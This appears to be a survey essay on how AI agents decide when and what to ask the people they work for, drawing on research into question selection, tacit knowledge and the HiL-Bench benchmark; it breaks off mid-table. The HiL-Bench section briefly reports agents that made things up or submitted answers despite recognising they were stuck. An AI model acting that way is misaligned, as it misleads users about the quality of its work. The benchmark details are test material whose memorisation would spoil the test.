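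Dong and colleagues used a rule that looks only one question ahead in this game, yet GPT-4.1 asked more than eleven questions on average at that penalty per question. The model's stated beliefs were probably far from even, or it revised them too much for each possible answer. These errors may have offset the rule's failure to look further ahead. Information gain is a better guide early in such a game because it counts progress that becomes useful only later.

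The computation grows quickly as the agent searches further ahead. With five candidate yes/no questions, it has to evaluate 10 possible answers to look one question ahead, 80 sequences to look two ahead and 480 to look three ahead. A remedy that takes less computation is to treat pairs of questions as candidates too. Five questions make only ten pairs, and the agent can send both questions in a pair in one message. It then can't skip the question about the director if the client is busy, but it interrupts the manager only once.

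### Answers that serve several decisions

Some answers are useful beyond the decision that prompted the question. If an answer adds 18 to the value of today's lunch order and the interruption subtracts 25, the agent shouldn't ask. If the same fact also governs tomorrow's order, the answer adds 36 in total, so the agent should ask. If tomorrow's order is uncertain, the agent should ask when its probability is above about 39%, because 18 + 0.39 × 18 is about 25.

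This works only if the fact stays true, as a team member's allergy probably will, and the agent keeps a record of it.

How broad a question an agent should ask also depends on whether it can reuse the answer. Suppose an agent orders food for a team every week. It could ask the manager, "Is the standard menu all right today?", but the answer would help with only one order. "Does anyone on the team have a food allergy?" may take the manager longer to answer, but the agent can use the answer for every order until the team changes. An agent that considers only the current order has no reason to prefer the broader question, and may end up asking the narrow one every week.

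### Ranking questions in ordinary language

In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) applied expected value to questions that people ask on technical help forums. They collected 77,097 posts from three StackExchange sites, each with a reader's question about the post and the answer to it. In their example, someone wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is useful, but the make of their wifi card is irrelevant. Asking whether they run one particular version with one particular kernel is too narrow, because a "no" rules out only that combination.

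The system finds the ten most similar posts in the collection and takes the questions that readers asked about them as candidates. It scores each candidate q by

value(q) = Σ_a P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

where U is a neural network's estimate of how much more complete the post would be with the answer a. The formula doesn't subtract the worth of the post as it stands. This makes no difference to the ranking, but it means that the score can't tell the system whether to ask at all. The training data also didn't record whether anyone solved the poster's problem. The network learned to give a high score to the question and answer that had really followed a post and a low score to the other nine.

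Ten experts, working in pairs, judged the candidates for 500 posts. For 27.7% of posts, the system's top question was one that at least one expert had chosen as the best. The figure was 25.2% for a neural network of the same size without the expected-value calculation, and 17.5% for a random choice. However, the ten candidates always included the original question. When Rao and Daumé removed it, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant.

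The experts seldom agreed on the best question. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.15 on which question was best and 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. A post may often have several questions that are about equally good, and then avoiding useless questions matters more than finding the best one.

### Splitting the possible solutions

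Rao and Daumé's system could only reuse questions people had already asked. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new ones. In their version of the animal game, the model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far and writes five questions. It then works out the answer to each question for each animal, and asks the question that splits the 20 most evenly. The researchers reasoned that models are better at proposing solutions than at judging questions.

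The method treats all the sampled animals as equally likely instead of using the model's own probabilities, because a particular user may not want what most people want. The game had no fixed list of animals. After ten questions, the model ranked ten guesses and scored 10 if the right animal came first, 9 if it came second, and so on down to 0 if it was missing.

| How the agent chose its question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
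|---|---|---|
| Wrote a single question | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Wrote five and picked one by its own judgement | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Wrote five and calculated the gain from its own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Wrote five and calculated the gain with equal probabilities | 6.2 | 6.8 |

Assigning equal probabilities worked much better than using the model's own. With GPT-4o mini, though, most of the improvement came from writing five questions instead of one, and the calculation added little to the model's own judgement. Both models are now several generations old, so a current model may gain even less from the calculation.

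Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried the method on programming tasks, where the agent asked about test cases. It could ask a yes/no question, such as whether a given input should produce a given output, or an open question, such as what output an input should produce. It predicted the answers by running its candidate programs. After four questions, choosing by information gain again led to more accurate programs than letting the model choose, and open questions helped more than yes/no questions.

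The "user" in these tasks was a correct program that the researchers ran on each input, so it always gave the right answer. A person would have to work out the right output by hand. The researchers acknowledge that people may answer incorrectly or not know, but leave this out of the model as unpredictable noise. They also leave open how an agent should detect that a task is ambiguous and when it should stop asking.

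### A committee of language models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much five different language models disagree. The models answer the same request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups measures the disagreement. To choose a question, the method generates three candidates about different kinds of missing information, each with a simulated reply. The five models answer the request again with each reply added in turn, and the method chooses the question whose reply reduces entropy the most.

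The procedure takes up to 25 model calls per request, so Yang and colleagues used it only to create about 10,000 training examples. They then trained a small model on these examples, and it either answers or asks in a single step.

On the first of three test sets, a model trained on data that included the selection step decided whether to ask about as accurately as one trained on data without it (79.6% and 77.7%). But 55.2% of the first model's questions addressed the right kind of missing information, compared with 43.1% of the second's. Leaving out selection also lowered this share on the other two sets, from 71.6% to 50.5% and from 62.3% to 45.0%.

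The committee also detected gaps that a single model missed. On a test set where 88% of requests needed clarification, repeated samples from one model flagged 34% of requests, while one sample from each of the five models flagged 73%. On another set, where half of the requests needed clarification, the committee flagged 61% and the single model 31%. So different models are better than repeated samples at exposing other readings of a request, but they can also disagree when no clarification is needed.

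CLAIM simulates only one reply per question, whereas the formula for expected information gain averages over the possible replies. CLAIM can therefore select a question because its simulated reply happened to be helpful. The main tests also scored the question and did not check whether the user's answer improved the final result.

### Learning when to call on an expert

The methods so far treat each request separately. Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, have studied how the agent can rely on the expert less over time. An agent that only copies recorded demonstrations does badly after its first mistake, because the expert never made that mistake and so never showed how to recover from it.

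DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with this by letting the agent act. The expert then labels each situation the agent got into with the action the expert would have taken, and the agent retrains on all the labels collected so far. This takes a lot of labelling, so later versions ask selectively. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the agent is about to depart from what the expert would do. EnsembleDAgger relies partly on disagreement between several copies of the agent. ThriftyDAgger asks for help in situations that are unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, and keeps its requests within a limit the user sets.

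Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove limits on how rarely an agent can ask when some mistakes are irreparable. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. It never finds out how risky its own actions were, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, and its regret is how far that overall chance falls below the mentor's.

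The paper first proves that if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. There are more regions than questions, and the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

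The agent can do much better under two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that standard methods could learn if no mistake were catastrophic, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The paper's algorithm mostly follows its best estimate of the mentor's behaviour. It asks when the current situation is too unlike every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is considering, and occasionally at random. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

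The number of questions grows at most roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers this bound to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe this way can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. The table applies both formulas to a million steps, ignoring constants and slower-growing terms.

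| Features | 2024 limit on questions | 2025 limit on questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 (10%) | 32,000 (3%) |
| 5 | 534,000 (53%) | 316,000 (32%) |
| 10 | 720,000 (72%) | 534,000 (53%) |

These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer questions. Still, an agent that is guaranteed to become self-sufficient eventually could ask an enormous number of questions first.

Both papers also assume that the mentor's choice depends only on what the agent can see. An allergy the manager hasn't mentioned breaks this assumption. Today's order may look exactly like twenty earlier ones, so the algorithm would treat it as familiar and rarely ask.

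### A principal is not a labeller

In active learning, somebody has agreed to label data, and each label helps with thousands of later predictions, whereas a principal wants today's task done. A question that would teach the agent a lot about the principal may be a poor use of their time if the answer doesn't help with the task and the agent is unlikely to use it again.

The standard calculations also assume correct answers. If the principal gets one yes/no question in ten wrong at random, a question that splits the possibilities evenly provides 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, and identifying one of 100 animals takes about 13 questions on average instead of 7. Repeating a question may not help, because a manager who has forgotten an allergy will probably give the same wrong answer again.

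The question whose answer would be most informative may be one that the principal can't answer. Suppose one question would split the possibilities evenly, but the principal will reply "I don't know" 40% of the time, whatever the truth is. Its expected information gain is 0.6 bits. A question that the principal can always answer, and that splits the possibilities 20 to 80, has an expected gain of 0.72 bits, so it is the better choice.

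Questions also differ in how much effort they take to answer. An agent could identify an animal in one step by asking which of the 100 it is, but the principal would have to read the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few possible answers for this reason. But they count every question equally in their experiments, as do Dong and colleagues. It would be more realistic to give more weight to questions that are longer or take more work to answer.

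An active learner can usually choose from the whole pool of examples, but a language-model agent has to write its own candidate questions and may leave out the one that matters.

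## Drawing out knowledge that nobody has mentioned

A bakery's dispatcher asks an agent to plan tomorrow's delivery round. The agent has the addresses, the orders and the number of vans. One stop is a school that locks its gate from 8:30 to 9:00 while the children arrive. The agent has never considered the gate, and the dispatcher has known about it for so long that it doesn't seem worth mentioning. No method of ranking questions can help, because the agent's list doesn't include a question about the gate.

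### Why people leave things out

Software engineers have the same problem in requirements elicitation, when they interview customers about a system that doesn't exist yet. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes three kinds of gap. In a known unknown, the analyst suspects that the customer has some information and so can ask for it. In an unknown known, the customer has the information but doesn't pass it on, and the analyst doesn't suspect that it exists. In an unknown unknown, neither of them has it. The locked gate is an unknown known. An overnight road closure that nobody at the bakery has heard about is an unknown unknown, and the agent would have to learn of it from another source.

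*Unknown knowns* (2011), the summary of a conference panel, says that people may leave such knowledge unmentioned because they want to keep it for their own advantage, don't see its value, have tried and failed to explain it, or don't realise that they have it.

Facts that people take for granted are the simplest case. One of Ferrari and colleagues' customers was an art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings. The historian knew that many of the relevant picture archives existed only on paper but didn't think this mattered. The analyst found this out by asking whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files.

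Skills are harder to draw out, because people stop noticing the steps of something they do well. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared how three experts taught an emergency airway operation with a full list of its steps. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews about the same operation, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questioning. Three experts are a very small sample.

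People can't express some preferences until they see an option. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users, gives the example of a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes but wants them after learning about them. Similarly, *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) says that consumers in 2006 could not have asked for touchscreen phones, and recommends watching how people work around the products they have.

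### A possibility missing from the belief

A state that isn't in the agent's belief adds nothing to the value of any question. Adding it with a probability of 0 doesn't help, because Bayes' rule gives its probability after an answer y as

b_y(θ) = b(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y)

If b(θ) is 0, then b_y(θ) is also 0, whatever the principal says. Information gain fails for the same reason.

Suppose a new, faster round would reach the school at 8:40. It is worth 100 if the van can get in and −100 if it can't. The drivers' usual round reaches the school at 7:30 and is worth 90 either way. An agent that puts the chance of a locked gate at 10% would choose the usual round. If it asked first, it could use the faster round nine times out of ten and average 99, so asking is worth 9.

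An agent that has never thought of the gate values the faster round at 100 and the question at 0, so it won't ask, however little time asking would take. But at the same 10% risk, its plan is worth only 80, and asking would gain it 19. The question is worth more to this agent than to the one that thought of the gate, because the other agent could at least take precautions.

### Keeping some probability for the unforeseen

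Economists call this condition unawareness. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how a person's beliefs should change when they discover a new action or outcome. In their model, the old possibilities keep their relative odds. For example, an agent might think a clear road is three times as likely as a traffic jam, then learn that the road could also be closed. If it gives closure a 20% chance, under this rule it should give a clear road 60% and a jam 20%. The rule seems wrong when the discovery should change the relative odds of the old possibilities, as when the roadworks that might close the road also make a jam more likely.

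Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, consider someone who, before any discovery, expects to be surprised but can't say by what. They add an outcome that means "none of the above". In their example, two medicines can each succeed or fail, which makes four possible states. If each can also have an effect that nobody has imagined, there are nine. The decision maker gives a probability to the states with an unknown effect and a utility to the unknown effect itself, so someone who fears the unknown will be more cautious than someone who finds it exciting.

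An agent can use the same device. Let ε be the chance that something it hasn't thought of will ruin the faster round, again with a value of −100. The faster round is then worth 100 − 200ε, so the agent should prefer the usual round when ε is above 5%, even though it can't name anything wrong with the faster one.

The reserve also gives a general question some value. At ε = 8%, the faster round is worth 84 and the usual one 90, so without asking, the agent would use the usual one. It could instead show the dispatcher the faster round and go back to the usual one if the dispatcher sees a problem. If the dispatcher would catch three in four problems, asking is worth 95.4, a gain of 5.4 before counting the dispatcher's time. If the dispatcher would catch fewer than about 39% of problems, the agent should use the usual round without asking.

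Karni and Vierø infer these probabilities from a person's choices and don't say how large they should be. An agent could start from its record. If four of its last fifty new plans ran into something that nobody had listed, 8% is a reasonable first estimate. A surprise can also raise or lower the reserve. Karni and Vierø note that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, while discovering atoms opened up new questions. An agent that has just learned about one locked gate should probably expect similar trouble at other schools.

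But the reserve is mainly a reason to ask questions that can bring out something the agent hasn't thought of, since it gives no reason to ask about gates rather than low bridges. Some kinds of question bring out such things much better than others.

### Six ways to ask about one delivery round

| Form | In the delivery round | Can bring out | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Is there anything I should know about tomorrow?" | What is already on the dispatcher's mind, such as a driver being ill | Facts too familiar to mention |
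| Named parameter | "When is each stop closed to vans?" | The gate's hours | Anything the agent has no category for |
| Concrete case | "Van 2 reaches the school at 8:40. Will that work?" | The gate, even if the agent never thought of gates | Problems at other stops |
| Pair of options | A shorter round, and one that crosses the river only once | A preference that the dispatcher can't put into words | Which difference decided the choice |
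| Draft to correct | The whole timetable | Several problems at once | Errors that the dispatcher overlooks |
| Demonstration | A driver's usual round, watched or logged | Habits and skills | The reasons for them, and situations that didn't arise |

Asking about a named parameter works only if the agent already suspects that access hours matter. If the agent instead asks about a concrete case, giving a place and a time, the dispatcher can recognise a conflict that the agent didn't know to look for. The agent can't ask about all thirty stops, so it should pick those where the new plan differs most from earlier rounds.

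Asking the dispatcher to choose between two rounds is useful when they dislike a plan but can't say why. But if the rounds differ in length, river crossings and driver, the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. The agent learns more from two rounds that differ in only one respect, though it then needs more pairs.

A demonstration might show that a driver always parks by the church and walks to two nearby shops. The agent can copy this without knowing whether the reason is that the shops have no parking or that the driver likes the café next door. Explaining every habit would take the driver a long time, so the agent should ask only about the habits its plan would change.

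It makes sense to study the logged rounds first, then send the dispatcher a draft with the two or three most doubtful stops written out as cases. This takes little of the dispatcher's time and doesn't rely on them to check every line.

### What analysts and interviewers do

In a study by Ferrari and colleagues, one analyst conducted 34 simulated interviews and marked 232 remarks as ambiguous. The researchers concluded that an ambiguous remark often leads to knowledge the customer hasn't stated, if the analyst notices the ambiguity and asks about it. When the customers were specialists in fields such as art history and medicine, 61% of the unstated knowledge uncovered this way was about their field. When the customers were software engineers, 59% was about what the system should do. The researchers classified the remarks themselves and warn against drawing general conclusions from the numbers.

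The method fails when the analyst settles on a wrong meaning without noticing. One customer wanted an automatic baby swing whose movement could "change". The analyst thought this meant speed, and learned only later, from a remark that didn't fit, that the customer meant direction. Language models are prone to the same mistake because they can produce a plausible reading of almost anything. If the dispatcher says the school is "awkward in the mornings", the agent should ask what that means instead of adding ten minutes to the stop.

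The art historian's case suggests that an agent can also draw out knowledge by putting its assumptions into its questions. "In which format do you have the pictures?" implied that the pictures were digital, and the customer corrected this. An agent could ask a dispatcher, "Shall I assume that vans can get into every stop all morning?" The dispatcher might say yes carelessly, but can at least see what the agent has assumed.

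Researchers who built expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s developed other methods, which *BC Protocol* (2026) summarises. In a think-aloud session, experts say what they are thinking while they work. The Critical Decision Method takes them back through a difficult case to reconstruct how they judged it. An agent could ask the dispatcher about the last round that went badly and what the first sign of trouble was. This gives the dispatcher a real case to remember, while a general question like "How do you plan a round?" is more likely to get a tidy summary.

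### Choices and the reasons people give for them

When people are asked to explain a choice, their explanation may also be wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

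In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs raised the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students explained these answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson point out that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that other influences may have mattered more than the ones they tested. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of a choice, and that people might still be able to observe their own decision-making accurately. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the agent much. The agent asks why the dispatcher prefers one round in order to predict the next choice, and for that it needs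 the causes.

So an agent should generally trust a series of choices over a single explanation. It should also vary the order in which it shows the options. Position affected which stockings people chose when the stockings were identical, and it may also affect a choice between two similar delivery rounds.

### Language models that draw out preferences

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) helped establish research on using language models to draw out unstated knowledge. In its approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model writes its own questions instead of picking examples from a fixed pool.

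In an experiment with 388 participants, GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes/no questions, and asked others to judge cases it had made up. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person had five minutes, after which GPT-4 predicted their judgements on new cases. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or labelled existing articles.

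GPT-4 made better predictions from yes/no questions than from written paragraphs in every comparison, though the study was too small to confirm this for the question about bread. Across its three forms, GATE had a modest advantage, beating the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. People generally found answering questions no harder than writing a paragraph.

The email task shows most clearly why the form matters. The written paragraphs led to slightly worse predictions than no information at all, and the made-up cases were the only form that led to significantly better ones. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

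In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater to see which preferences each form can draw out. Participants could answer at once, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature, but which features varied from person to person. Participants who asked for examples went on to answer in 85% of cases, and those who asked for an explanation did so in 75%. Any written answer counted, so these figures don't show that the preferences were stable.

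Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who follow this pattern. For the average clothing shopper, a plain question could bring out only about 6 of 37 relevant features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences, but after five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. The simulation assumes that plain questions can't reach most features, so it can't confirm that this is true of people, but it shows that the agent didn't adapt when questions weren't enough.

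Writing has the same difficulty. In an example from *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user wants an essay with a "unique tone" and can't say what kind, but can tell that one draft is too emotional and the next too distant. The paper's simulated users have wants that range from broad to specific, and they can state only the ones they have discovered so far. During training, a model earns a reward for each want its reply helps the user discover, and loses some reward for long replies.

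Simply telling models to help users discover what they wanted had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked questions that users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training improved discovery by around 10% over the best alternative and shortened conversations by about a third. In a separate study with 75 people, users were more satisfied with the trained model and spent less time.

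### Needs that only earlier answers reveal

An agent can't list all its questions at the start, because some depend on what it finds first. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, describe a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but remembers neither the order number nor the email address. One agent asked for those two details sixteen times. A better agent uses the customer's name and zip code to find the account, then the order, then the boots.

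Levy and colleagues use "horizontal proactivity" for pursuing an unstated need that the agent can already name, such as the account, and "vertical proactivity" for pursuing one that only new evidence reveals, such as the order. They represent each task as a graph that links two needs when the agent must meet one before it can name the other.

They used these graphs to train an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions. At one step of a recorded run, they sampled eight alternative questions and continued the run from each. The model learned to prefer questions that led to the required evidence sooner, and to keep asking while evidence was missing. A separate model, which the training left unchanged, wrote the draft answer.

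On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence. The same model with only a prompt and the same number of questions found 78.3%. On two similar sets, training raised the share from 78.4% to 85.5% and from 88.2% to 93.1%. The extra evidence hardly affected the final answers, whose score on MuSiQue rose from 41.1% to 43.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

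The results were more useful in simulated customer service. On 25 shop tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 13% to 34% with one prompt and from 12% to 32% with another, and it asked fewer questions. A model fifteen times larger completed 17% and 19% of the tasks.

Most of these questions are searches of records, so the study offers little evidence about facts that only a person knows. It does show the benefit of asking the right source, since the customer could not have supplied the order number. The vertical idea also applies to questions put to people. Once the dispatcher has mentioned the locked gate, the agent can ask whether the caretaker has a key, which it could not have planned to ask beforehand.

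### Will better models infer what people don't say?

Agents may no longer need to draw such facts out if models become good enough at inferring them. The best evidence for this is Cho, Funk and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations in which a child makes a maths mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. The model wrote down the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Earlier researchers had produced a similar guide by interviewing four expert tutors.

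Novice tutors then replied to new mistakes, using either one of the guides or none. On a ten-point scale, those with no guide scored 0.84 below the experts, those with the interview guide scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's guide scored 0.09 above, about level with the experts. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the advantage over the interview guide was mainly in how caring the replies were, with no significant difference in how useful they were. Still, the model found something in the experts' behaviour that the experts had not made clear in their own account.

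For *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 phone tasks with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by looking around. For instance, someone who turns on "Do Not Disturb" at a medical appointment may still need calls from emergency contacts. The best of 16 models met every requirement in only 48.3% of tasks, partly because the researchers had discarded tasks that all their trial models passed. Agents could have discovered every requirement they missed, so better models could probably find many more of them.

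By contrast, *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) took 40 recruiters' requirements and hid half the details of each. A short interview with a simulated recruiter recovered 4.9 times as many of the hidden details as reading the request alone. The share of hidden locations recovered rose from 0% to 75%. The simulated recruiter always answered truthfully, which favors the interview. Still, an agent can't learn which city a recruiter has in mind by reading a request that gives no hint of it.

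*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) makes a comparable point about facts stored in language models. General knowledge may narrow a founding year to between 1500 and 2025, but identifying the exact year still takes about 9 bits that a model can't derive. If the school's gate has a four-digit code, even the most capable model has 10,000 possibilities to choose from. Kurz and colleagues' result about identical inputs applies here, because the agent sees the same inputs whatever the code is.

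I think the private-facts side is right about facts that leave no trace, and the inference side is right about skills and habits that do leave one. Cho and colleagues' comparison supports this. When GPT-4o wrote its guide without the conversations, the guide did no better than the interview guide, so its advantage came from observing the experts rather than from the model's prior knowledge.

Better models should also help with facts they can't infer, because they are more likely to realise that such a fact might exist. A capable agent can't work out when this school locks its gate, but it may know that schools often restrict vehicles while children arrive, so it can ask. It may also notice in the drivers' logs that no van has ever reached the school between 8:30 and 9:00. But if the school changed its hours by phone this morning, the agent will infer the wrong time from the logs, and only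 the person who took the call can correct it.

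## Benchmarks that withhold facts from the agent

It is hard to tell from an agent's ordinary work how often it misses facts like the locked gate, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore take a task that agents can solve, remove a fact that the solution depends on, and give the agent some way to ask for it. They then compare its results with those on the complete task.

Most of these benchmarks also run the incomplete task without letting the agent ask, which shows how much the missing fact matters. If an agent solves 90% of the complete tasks, 10% of the incomplete ones without asking and 50% with asking, asking has recovered half of the 80-point drop caused by the missing facts. The complete version is an essential control, since an agent might fail an incomplete task simply because the task is hard.

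### How HiL-Bench hides its facts

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built this way. Half are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are from BIRD, a collection of questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. Specialists edited gaps into each task, usually three to five, for a total of 1,131.

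In 42% of the gaps, a value is missing, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on schools in northern California that lists schools in southern California. In these cases, the agent doesn't know which of the two statements the user meant.

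Each gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have one exact answer that appeared nowhere the agent could look. Reviewers rejected anything an experienced developer might guess, such as three retries or port 8080. The researchers also ran models on every task and kept a task only if the models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

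Most gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. An agent may not realise that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven rating columns. To check this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and let it ask questions, but withheld the database and the business rules. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access to both. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often in the request itself.

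This complicates the advice to ask early. An agent that sends all its questions before starting will miss most of the gaps in tasks like these, while one that waits may build on a wrong guess. The best time to ask is probably after the agent has explored the task but before it has done much work that depends on the answers.

### The question tool and Ask-F1

Agents ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question", as it would for a question as broad as "Could you clarify the requirements?"

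An agent that asks about several missing facts in one message gets an answer to at most one of them. This makes scoring simple, but it penalises the agent for grouping its questions, which a busy principal may well prefer.

The tool also rejects some good questions. When the researchers compared it with human judgements, it accepted 91% of the relevant questions. If the errors are independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would have at least one rejected on about 31% of tasks. The agent can rephrase and try again, and the researchers added accepted phrasings to tasks where the tool rejected too many good questions.

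Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In their example, a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its precision is 4/50 = 8%, its recall is 4/5 = 80%, and its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't make up for dozens of useless questions by finding most of the gaps.

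An agent can score higher on Ask-F1 and still do worse on the task. If a correct solution requires filling five gaps, an agent that asks four good questions and then stops scores 89% but fails. An agent that resolves all five gaps but also asks five useless questions scores only 67%, even though it has all the answers it needs to succeed.

### What the April models did

The table gives the original results from April 2026. "Complete" is the pass@3 rate (success in at least one of three attempts) when the agent has all the information, and "Asking" is the rate when some information is missing and the agent has the question tool. "Questions" is the average number of questions per task, and the other figures are percentages.

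| Model | Complete | Asking | Questions | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 6.6 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 4.5 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
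| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask, but the pass rates make the models look worse at noticing gaps than they were. The database tasks have four gaps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them. An agent that resolved each gap independently with that probability would resolve all four in only about 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to Claude's 39%.

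GPT-5.3 Codex asked about one question per database task, so even perfect questions would have resolved only a quarter of the gaps. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions than there were gaps, but only about one in four addressed a gap. Trinh and colleagues suggest that gaps are harder to notice in code because models know enough about common engineering practice to fill each gap with a standard choice.

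They also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on false beliefs. For instance, when asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude explored at length and sometimes recognised that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini asked more questions on the database tasks, but they were often too broad.

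In *HiL-Bench*, a summary for the company's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) conclude that one model needs to learn to detect uncertainty, another to act on it, and the third to ask precisely. They report that Claude knew it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because there were only 20 such runs, all on database tasks and without a question tool. With the tool, the figure was 40%, compared with 35% for GPT-5.3 Codex. However, Claude was the only model they saw state outright that a task was infeasible.

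### Where the leaderboard stands

Newer models score much higher. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (77.3), Grok 4.7 (76.0) and Muse Ember 1.0 (74.0). Each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the order of these four is uncertain.

These numbers are pass@3 rather than Ask-F1. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 4.33%, which is 13 of 300 tasks. In April, its pass rate averaged about 4% over the two kinds of task, while its Ask-F1 was 22% on one and 33% on the other.

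Scale Labs gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 38.3 in the ranking, but calls it the best model, with 24%, in the accompanying text. The 24% is the average of the model's April results, 39.3% and 9.4%, so the text evidently dates from the launch. Scale Labs doesn't explain why the score has changed, and the other models' April results offer only a clue.

| Model | April average | December ranking |
|---|---|---|
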